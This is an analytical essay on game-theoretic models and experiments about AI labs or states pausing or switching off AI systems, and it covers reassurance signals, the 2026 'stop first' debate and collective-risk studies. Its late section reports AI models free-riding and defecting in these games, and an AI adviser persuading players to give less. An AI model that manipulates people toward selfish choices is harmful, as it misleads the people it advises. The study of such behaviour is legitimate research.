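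*Demonstrating Restraint* includes a formal model of reassurance between a United States that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and a rival that fears it. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival doesn't know which. After seeing a signal, the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If it doesn't, the United States gets its advantage and decides whether to use it. For illustration, suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and an aggressive United States would gain 20 by dominating its rival, which would lose 50.

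The model compares four kinds of cost:

| Kind of cost | When the United States bears it | Does it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the cost is at least 20 |
| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Yes, if the cost is at least 20 |

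A sunk cost fails to reassure because an aggressive state is more willing to bear it than a restrained one. A restrained United States would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 30 because it would also gain 20 afterwards. The exploiter with g = 7 was in the same position.

A public promise constrains a government if breaking it would damage the government's reputation. If that damage lowered its payoff by at least 20, even an aggressive United States would keep its word, so the rival wouldn't need to know whether the United States was aggressive. But a state that dominated the world might care little about its reputation.

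The paper considers reducible costs more promising because they don't depend on anyone's disapproval. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. It is hard to decide how many chips would be enough, since a loss that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that advanced AI had made far richer.

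The rival also has to consider that intentions can change. An election could bring in a more aggressive government, or power could make the existing government more ambitious. If the rival thinks there is more than a 20% chance of either change, it expects to lose more than 10 by waiting, so it goes to war even if it believes the present government is sincere.

The paper models promises not to use an advantage and leaves aside promises not to develop superintelligence. A state that switches off its system gives up some of the advantage itself, so its rival has less to fear from a change of government. But if the state could quickly switch it back on, the rival would still have to worry about who would be in charge later.

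### The dispute over stopping first

In autumn 2026 people concerned about AI safety disagreed publicly over whether a company should stop before its rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander started the dispute on 31 October with *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for the view that safety-minded companies and countries must stop even if they expect others to keep racing, and that those companies' employees should quit.

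Alexander would prefer a global pause, ideally one lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. In his fallback, Plan C, the leading companies pause together for as long as their lead allows, provided they take safety seriously. They use nearly superintelligent AI to do alignment research during the pause, then release their own system just before the others catch up. Alexander objects that some people who call for unilateral stops would sacrifice Plan C for an "infinitesimal" improvement in the chances of Plan A.

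Plan C places the safety-minded companies in an assurance game with each other and assumes that everyone else will run regardless. If that is right, a company that stops early loses its lead and gets nothing in return. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander accepted that the safety-minded companies might also fail to agree on a pause.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts in practice to racing ahead on the grounds that "we are the good guys". He prefers rules that would still work if everyone followed them, and worries about conflicts in which both sides sincerely believe they are right. Plan C also creates a problem of reassurance, because until the final pause a company that follows it behaves just like an exploiter, and a rival who would have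 joined a pause cannot tell the difference.

Waiting also makes the trust problem harder. If g rises from 4 to 4.8 as superintelligence gets closer, the required confidence in the assurance example rises from 50% to 83%. Once g is above 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But a company that stopped at that point would be giving up more, so its rivals would have better reason to believe it.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answered that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a leading company stops its capability research on terms that suit its own teams, and invites others to help improve the definition of a pause. The company moves staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow.

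This limits the loss. Suppose a company stops for three months and then restarts unless its rival has joined:

| Game | Rival's best reply | Stopping for good, compared with both running | Stopping for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance (g = 4, c = 6, h = 5) | Stop | Gains 5 a year once the rival joins | The same |
| Prisoner's dilemma (g = 4, c = 6, h = 2) | Run | Loses 4 a year | Loses 1 in total |
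| Chicken (g = 6, c = 4, h = 5) | Run | Gains 1 a year, while the rival gains 6 | The company has no reason to restart |

A company with the assurance payoffs loses only 0.25 if it pauses and its rival doesn't join. If the rival does join, even one year of joint restraint is worth 5, so pausing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 5%. The company would need 50% confidence if both sides chose at the same time, but here the rival can see the pause and respond. A trustworthy rival still has to be convinced, and if the exploiter it fears has g = 4, a three-month pause is long enough only if the rival could detect a restart in less than three months.

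In chicken, the deadline is an empty threat. If the rival keeps running, the company gets −4 by staying off and −5 by restarting, so the rival can ignore the deadline. The company has then conceded, although it is still better off than if both had kept running.

Gorbachev's test halt was also a limited, conditional pause, and its repeated extensions show that a deadline can be hard to keep. Irving recognises that attaching a condition to a pause creates difficulties as well as removing some. A company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have responded, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

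Alexander could reply that the three months would come out of the time available for Plan C. Suppose a company has a six-month lead, and a month of alignment research at the end of it is worth two months now. A three-month stop would use up three of those late months, but alignment work during the stop would make up for half the loss. If the stop led to a joint pause of two and a half years, and research stayed as useful as it is now, the pause would be worth 15 late months. A 10% chance of getting that pause would then justify the stop. For a joint pause of twenty years, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. So even if Alexander is right about Plan C, the argument against a short stop works only if the chance of success is very small.

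In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that many of the good outcomes may come through Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks many of the disputed actions help both plans. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help Plan C on balance and extreme ones to risk harming it.

Mowshowitz also argues on moral grounds that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. In the model, a moral objection to running a system adds to h, and a strong enough objection makes stopping dominant in all three games. But it doesn't change the rival's payoffs, so a rival in a prisoner's dilemma or chicken will keep running its system. Mowshowitz thinks people help when they leave the leading companies and raise the alarm. Someone who gives up a well-paid job sends a costly signal that the danger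 is real, which might raise the rival's estimate of h, but the rival can't learn from the resignation what the company will do.

### Pausing first to convince China

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States, rather than a single company, to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland (2026) sets out the group's case in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The pause is meant to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and the United States would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The group thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it sees little chance of success without China's cooperation.

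This plan works if China is in an assurance game and wrongly believes that the United States is an exploiter. If China is in a prisoner's dilemma, the United States loses part of its lead before it resumes. If both are in a game of chicken, China has good reason to drag out the negotiations. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also worries about unwisely giving ground to authoritarian governments, but thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would show a lot of restraint.

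A pause by the leader should be more convincing than an offer of a joint freeze. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so an exploiter would be happy to propose it. An American pause would let China catch up, which an exploiter would want to avoid. But Lifland also proposes that the United States try to slow China down if the talks fail. Chinese officials who expected this might see the pause as a way to gain time.

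Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is too small to prove much. Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. An exploiter could easily accept so small a setback. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research. If Anthropic kept this up while AI took over AI research, the group estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

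The delay may also have sent Beijing a mixed message. Amodei disclosed it in an essay in which he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". One company's restraint may do little to reassure Beijing while other American companies race. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

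### Whether switching off would be more convincing

None of these proposals would switch off a system that people use. An operator loses more from a shutdown than from a pause, so a shutdown might seem a stronger signal.

But the extra loss has to fall more heavily on an exploiter, and the dependence cost, d, probably doesn't, because users miss the system just as much whatever its operator intends. In the earlier example, an exploiter loses four times as much as a trustworthy side by stopping first. If d is 0.5, the exploiter's yearly loss rises from 4 to 4.5 and the trustworthy side's from 1 to 1.5, so the exploiter loses only three times as much. A high d also gives even a trustworthy operator a reason to switch the system back on, which makes the shutdown harder for a rival to trust.

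Whether a shutdown reassures a rival also depends on the reason for it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 because the law required it, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update because users complained. A rival could learn from these cases how the companies respond to orders and complaints, but not whether either would make a sacrifice for joint restraint.

The clearest advantage of switching off a public system is that rivals can see it. Millions of people notice within minutes when a public chatbot stops working. By contrast, Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to computing power, so a company could continue it during a supposed pause. However, a company that switched off its chatbot could use the freed chips to train a successor, speeding up its development while appearing to rivals to make a sacrifice.

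A public system can come back within a day, as Fable 5 did, so a shutdown is weak evidence of what the operator will do next month. Rivals would notice the restart just as quickly, though. A paused company can also resume research quickly, but it can't recover the months it has lost.

An operator could reassure its rival more convincingly by both taking the system offline and leaving its chips idle where the rival could inspect them than by doing either alone. Dismantling the data centre would be more convincing still, but the operator would give up its means of retaliation, so it would need to trust the rival more before doing this.

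## Experiments on groups facing a shared catastrophe

A joint shutdown could require five or ten operators to switch off, rather than two. Since 2008, researchers have studied how groups behave when every member must give something up to prevent a disaster that would hurt them all. Most were studying climate change, so their players gave up money rather than switching off a running system.

### The collective-risk dilemma

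Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Students played ten rounds in groups of six, and each started with €40. In every round each player put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account and then saw what the others had given. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept the rest of their money. If it didn't, they lost the rest with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. Ten groups played each version:

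| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Each player's payoff if all give €2 a round | Each player's expected payoff if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10%, players were better off missing the target, because reaching it cost more than the expected loss. At 50%, reaching the target and giving nothing were worth the same on average. The result at 90% is harder to explain, because half the groups failed, mostly by a small amount, even though success would have left each player with five times as much on average as giving nothing.

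Part of the explanation is that the game combines assurance and chicken. Players want to give if the others will give enough to reach the target, but they would rather someone else made up any shortfall. Suppose the account is €2 short of the target before the last round, at €118, and each of the six players has about €20 left. Paying €2 leaves a player with about €18, while missing the target leaves an expected €2. Any player would therefore pay if sure that nobody else would, but all six can hope that someone else will.

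### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they needed to give. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested players who didn't. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, a catastrophe cost each member about €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

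| Chips needed | Loss to each member | Average contributed by the group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

A spinning wheel picked the uncertain numbers after the students had contributed. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 gave so little that catastrophe was certain. The other four reduced its probability to between 80% and 93%, but it still occurred in all four.

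Barrett (2012) had predicted this pattern in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine members have given 15 chips each. The tenth can prevent the catastrophe by also giving 15 chips, which costs €6 and earns back €0.75. The net cost of €5.25 is less than the €15 the member would otherwise lose, so everyone giving 15 chips is an equilibrium. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, which makes this a coordination problem like the assurance game.

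If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the probability of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. Every chip also earns each member €0.05. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma because an expensive chip is worth €0.20 to the member who pays €1 for it, but €2 to the group of ten.

Doubt about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than €5.25. This result is less reassuring for AI, because Barrett and Dannenberg's students knew that crossing the threshold would hurt them, whereas AI operators may doubt that there is any danger. A student who thought there was only a 30% chance of losing the €15 would expect to lose €4.50, and would do better to keep the €5.25. Milinski's groups behaved similarly when the chance of loss was low.

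### How much uncertainty a group can tolerate

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how wide the range of possible thresholds can be before cooperation breaks down. Suppose a group plans to give enough to be completely safe, and one member considers holding back an expensive chip. This saves €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 the chip would have earned. If the range is w chips wide, holding back also raises the probability of catastrophe by 1/w, which costs the member an expected €15/w. Holding back is worthwhile if w exceeds 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

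Behaviour changed close to that line:

| Possible thresholds | Width | Outcome for the ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None avoided it, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

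The results in the top and bottom rows match those from 2012 and probably come from the same groups, so they don't independently confirm the theory. The three middle rows are the new evidence, and they support it well.

Players mostly pledged what they meant to give when they knew the threshold, but when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they pledged almost 16 chips each on average and gave fewer than eight. Many said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute. AI companies that publicly support a slowdown while the danger is still vague may have the same motive.

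In theory, a larger loss lets a group tolerate more uncertainty. If the catastrophe cost each player €150 instead of €15, the line would move from 15.8 chips to about 158, and even the range from 100 to 200 would be narrow enough for cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg varied only the width of the range, so they did not test whether real players would respond to a larger loss as the formula predicts.

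### Warnings that arrive during the game

Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose their contributions only once. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used ten rounds, as Milinski had, with 240 people in groups of six. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range.

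| Information about the threshold | Average given by the group | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Only the more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The increase in safety from 42% to 61% could be due to chance, because each version had only ten groups. Even with the more precise warning, only two groups gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, and accepted a 50% chance of disaster to save $2 each.

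Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty does less damage when people play repeatedly, since groups facing an unknown threshold had almost no chance of avoiding catastrophe in the one-shot games. However, the range of possible thresholds in their experiment started at zero, so every dollar contributed reduced the risk of catastrophe. In Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, the first 100 chips did not reduce it at all. The range may therefore explain as much of the difference between the experiments as repetition does.

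These players knew that every value in the range was equally likely, whereas AI operators don't know the odds of different thresholds. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether not knowing the odds makes matters worse, according to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*. Better information won't necessarily help. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) models players who can pay to learn the threshold, and finds that this information sometimes raises the success rate and sometimes lowers it. Sharing it within the group makes cooperation possible at lower levels of risk, but false information does harm, especially if it comes from a well-connected player. A wrong safety report from a leading testing institute could have a similar effect on AI operators.

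### Rich players, poor players and pledges

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added inequality between players to Milinski's game. The target was again €120, and the chance of loss was 50%. For the first three rounds, a computer decided what each of the six players gave. In equal groups, it took €2 a round from everyone. In unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players, leaving them with €28, and nothing from the other three, who kept their €40. All groups then had €36 in the account and seven rounds to play. In some groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they planned to give.

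| | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If everyone in an unequal group gave €2 a round from then on, a poor player would finish with €14, the same as the expected payoff if nobody gave anything. The poor therefore had no reason to accept an equal share of the remaining cost. But the rich would finish with €26 rather than an expected €20, so they could afford to pay more. If each rich player gave €18 in total and each poor player €10, the rich would finish with €22 and the poor with €18, and both would be better off than if nobody gave.

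The rich gave more early on in successful groups, averaging €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end of the failed games, the poor had given about €18 each and the rich only €13. Afterwards, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have contributed more.

Ten groups per version is a small sample, and even the increase from two successes to six was only weakly significant. Tavoni and colleagues also did not choose which rich players would be generous, so some may have given more because they already expected their group to succeed. Still, later experiments also found that inequality leads to disputes over who should pay. In both *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* and *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, poorer players carried a disproportionate share of the burden.

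A laggard in AI resembles a poor player if an equal shutdown would leave it no better off. The leader could then offer it something, as in the models of unequal rivals. But a rich player who gives early loses only money, whereas an AI leader who stops early may also lose its lead. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for sharing the burden unequally than for having the leader stop first.

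Pledges worked for Tavoni's players because each knew the target and could see what the pledges added up to. The average player also gave almost exactly what they had promised for the last three rounds. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages between players improved results and helped cooperative players persist when the group fell behind, but did not change the behaviour of free riders who never intended to cooperate.

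### How AI models play these games

A leader deciding whether to switch off an AI system might ask another AI, or even the same one, for advice. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how 15 AI models choose in high-stakes situations such as military escalation. Each scenario is structured as a simple two-player game, and each model played against a copy of itself. In the first version, released in February 2026 with 2,009 scenarios, the models reached the best combined outcome for the two sides in 62% of cases. In the November version, which has 1,535 scenarios, they did so in 61%.

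Both copies cooperated in 77% of the chicken scenarios, 57% of the stag hunts and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. A model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may have reasoned well, since defecting is better for its own side. The failures to cooperate in stag hunts are more worrying for a joint shutdown, because both sides could have done better by cooperating, without any enforcement.

How a dilemma is presented also affects what AI models choose. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models cooperated less, and the share of socially best choices fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models defected about 91% of the time. A government that describes a standoff to an AI as a table of payoffs may therefore get more aggressive advice than one that describes what would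 happen to people.

A promise from the rival could make the models' advice worse. In the chicken scenarios, both sides refused to give way 6% of the time. This rose to 26% when the two copies of the model could exchange messages first, and to 38% when they could make contracts. When told that the other side would give way, the models often refused to do so themselves. That is the right response in chicken if the promise is true, but both sides had received the same promise. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a choice to each side worked much better, raising the share of socially best outcomes across all games by 31 percentage points.

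If both governments consulted the same model, they would be in roughly the position Cobben and colleagues tested. Scores averaged six points lower when the two sides used different models, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. The test included older models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may behave differently, but greater capability did not consistently lead to better joint outcomes. The models also made the choices themselves rather than advising a person who could reject their advice.

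In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five AI models play Milinski's game in groups of six. Four models gave about their fair share of 20 whether the chance of loss was 10% or 100%. Four of the five also gave when there was no risk and every contribution was wasted. Several correctly identified which strategy earned more at a given risk, but this hardly changed how they played. Advice from such a model to accept a fair share of a shutdown would be weak evidence that the danger justified one.

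The models' cooperation was also fragile. Groups made up only of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, because each player gave exactly its share. When Alibaba's Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six players, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. The others usually failed because Qwen gave nothing in the last round. Groups of models that gave more than they needed to could make up for the missing contribution.

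Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, a study of 1,283 participants, that an AI adviser can also influence people. Groups of up to five played five separate rounds. In each round, players had to give an average of six of their ten tokens or face an 80% chance of losing the rest. Some players discussed their choice with an AI that encouraged them to give more, and others with one that encouraged them to give less.

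| Adviser | Average number of successful rounds out of five |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.3 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored to the player | 4.2 |
| Selfish AI | 2.5 |
| Selfish AI, tailored to the player | 2.0 |

The benefit of cooperative advice faded after the first round, but the damage from selfish advice lasted throughout the game. This doesn't prove that people are easier to persuade to be selfish, because players without an adviser already gave 6.3 tokens on average, leaving little room for improvement, and the selfish AI suggested bigger changes than the cooperative one. Still, a state might find an AI adviser useful for discouraging its rivals from agreeing on a shutdown.

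### Applying the results to a shutdown

AI operators don't know how many systems have to be off before everyone is safe. Unlike the players in these experiments, they also can't contribute a little more or less, because each system is either on or off. We can test whether threshold uncertainty still undoes cooperation by returning to the two operators with g = 4 and c = 6. Each would lose K in a catastrophe. They believe there is a 40% chance that one running system is enough to cause a catastrophe and a 60% chance that it takes two.

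Stopping while the rival runs reduces the chance of catastrophe from 100% to 40%. Stopping when the rival has also stopped reduces it from 40% to zero. If K is 8, these reductions are worth 4.8 and 3.2, less than the stakes of 6 and 4, so running is dominant. If K is 20, they are worth 12 and 8, more than the stakes, so stopping is dominant.

| Cost of the catastrophe, K | One running system is known to be enough | It is known to take both | 40% chance that one is enough |
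|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Assurance game | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | Assurance game | Chicken | Stopping is dominant |

The laboratory result therefore carries over only if the catastrophe is small compared with what operators lose by stopping. With these stakes, the change comes at K = 10, the sum of g and c. Above that, not knowing the threshold can help, because each operator has to allow that its own shutdown might be decisive. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, similarly found that how risk falls as contributions rise strongly affects whether a group can cooperate.

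Having few operators helps for the same reason. Suppose there are ten, and the number that must stop is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each shutdown then reduces the chance of catastrophe by only ten percentage points. If K is 20, that reduction is worth 2 to an operator, which is less than the gain from running, so all ten keep running. Stopping is dominant only if K is above 60, compared with 12 for two operators who are equally unsure. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups of ten were therefore a harder test than a standoff between two states.

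This assumes that running every system is certain to cause the catastrophe. If an operator thinks there is only a 20% chance that the systems are dangerous, a K of 20 counts as 4, and two operators again face a prisoner's dilemma. The finding that people won't pay to prevent an unlikely loss therefore applies to shutdowns better than the finding about thresholds does. Operators would need to agree that the danger is real before negotiating over how many systems to switch off.

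A group that contributes only just enough can fail because of one person. Switching off AI also has this weakness, and it may be worse there. In Barrett and Dannenberg's version with a known threshold, both failures happened because one person gave far less than promised. A group can protect itself against this by giving more than it needs to. But if one running AI system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the operators who have stopped can't make up for the one who hasn't, because they have nothing left to switch off.

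Stopping in stages, beginning with the systems that matter least, would make a shutdown more like the laboratory game. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and others in which a target halfway through the game modestly improved a group's chances of reaching the final one. Partial steps might not reduce the danger from AI, but they could show who was willing to stop.

Success rates from these experiments are probably a poor guide to how often AI operators would succeed. The players had at most a few tens of euros or dollars at stake, and nobody could use the money they kept to overpower the others. An operator that keeps its AI running may gain that kind of power, which makes cooperation harder. But the players were also anonymous and could not inspect or punish each other, while states and companies have ways of doing both.

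Barrett and Dannenberg recommend using such powers when the threshold for catastrophe is too uncertain to deter anyone. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Joining became worthwhile for each country once it expected enough others to join. A shutdown treaty could similarly name the systems that must be switched off and deny advanced chips to any operator that kept one running. Operators would then know what they had to do to avoid a penalty, even if nobody knew how many systems could safely stay on.
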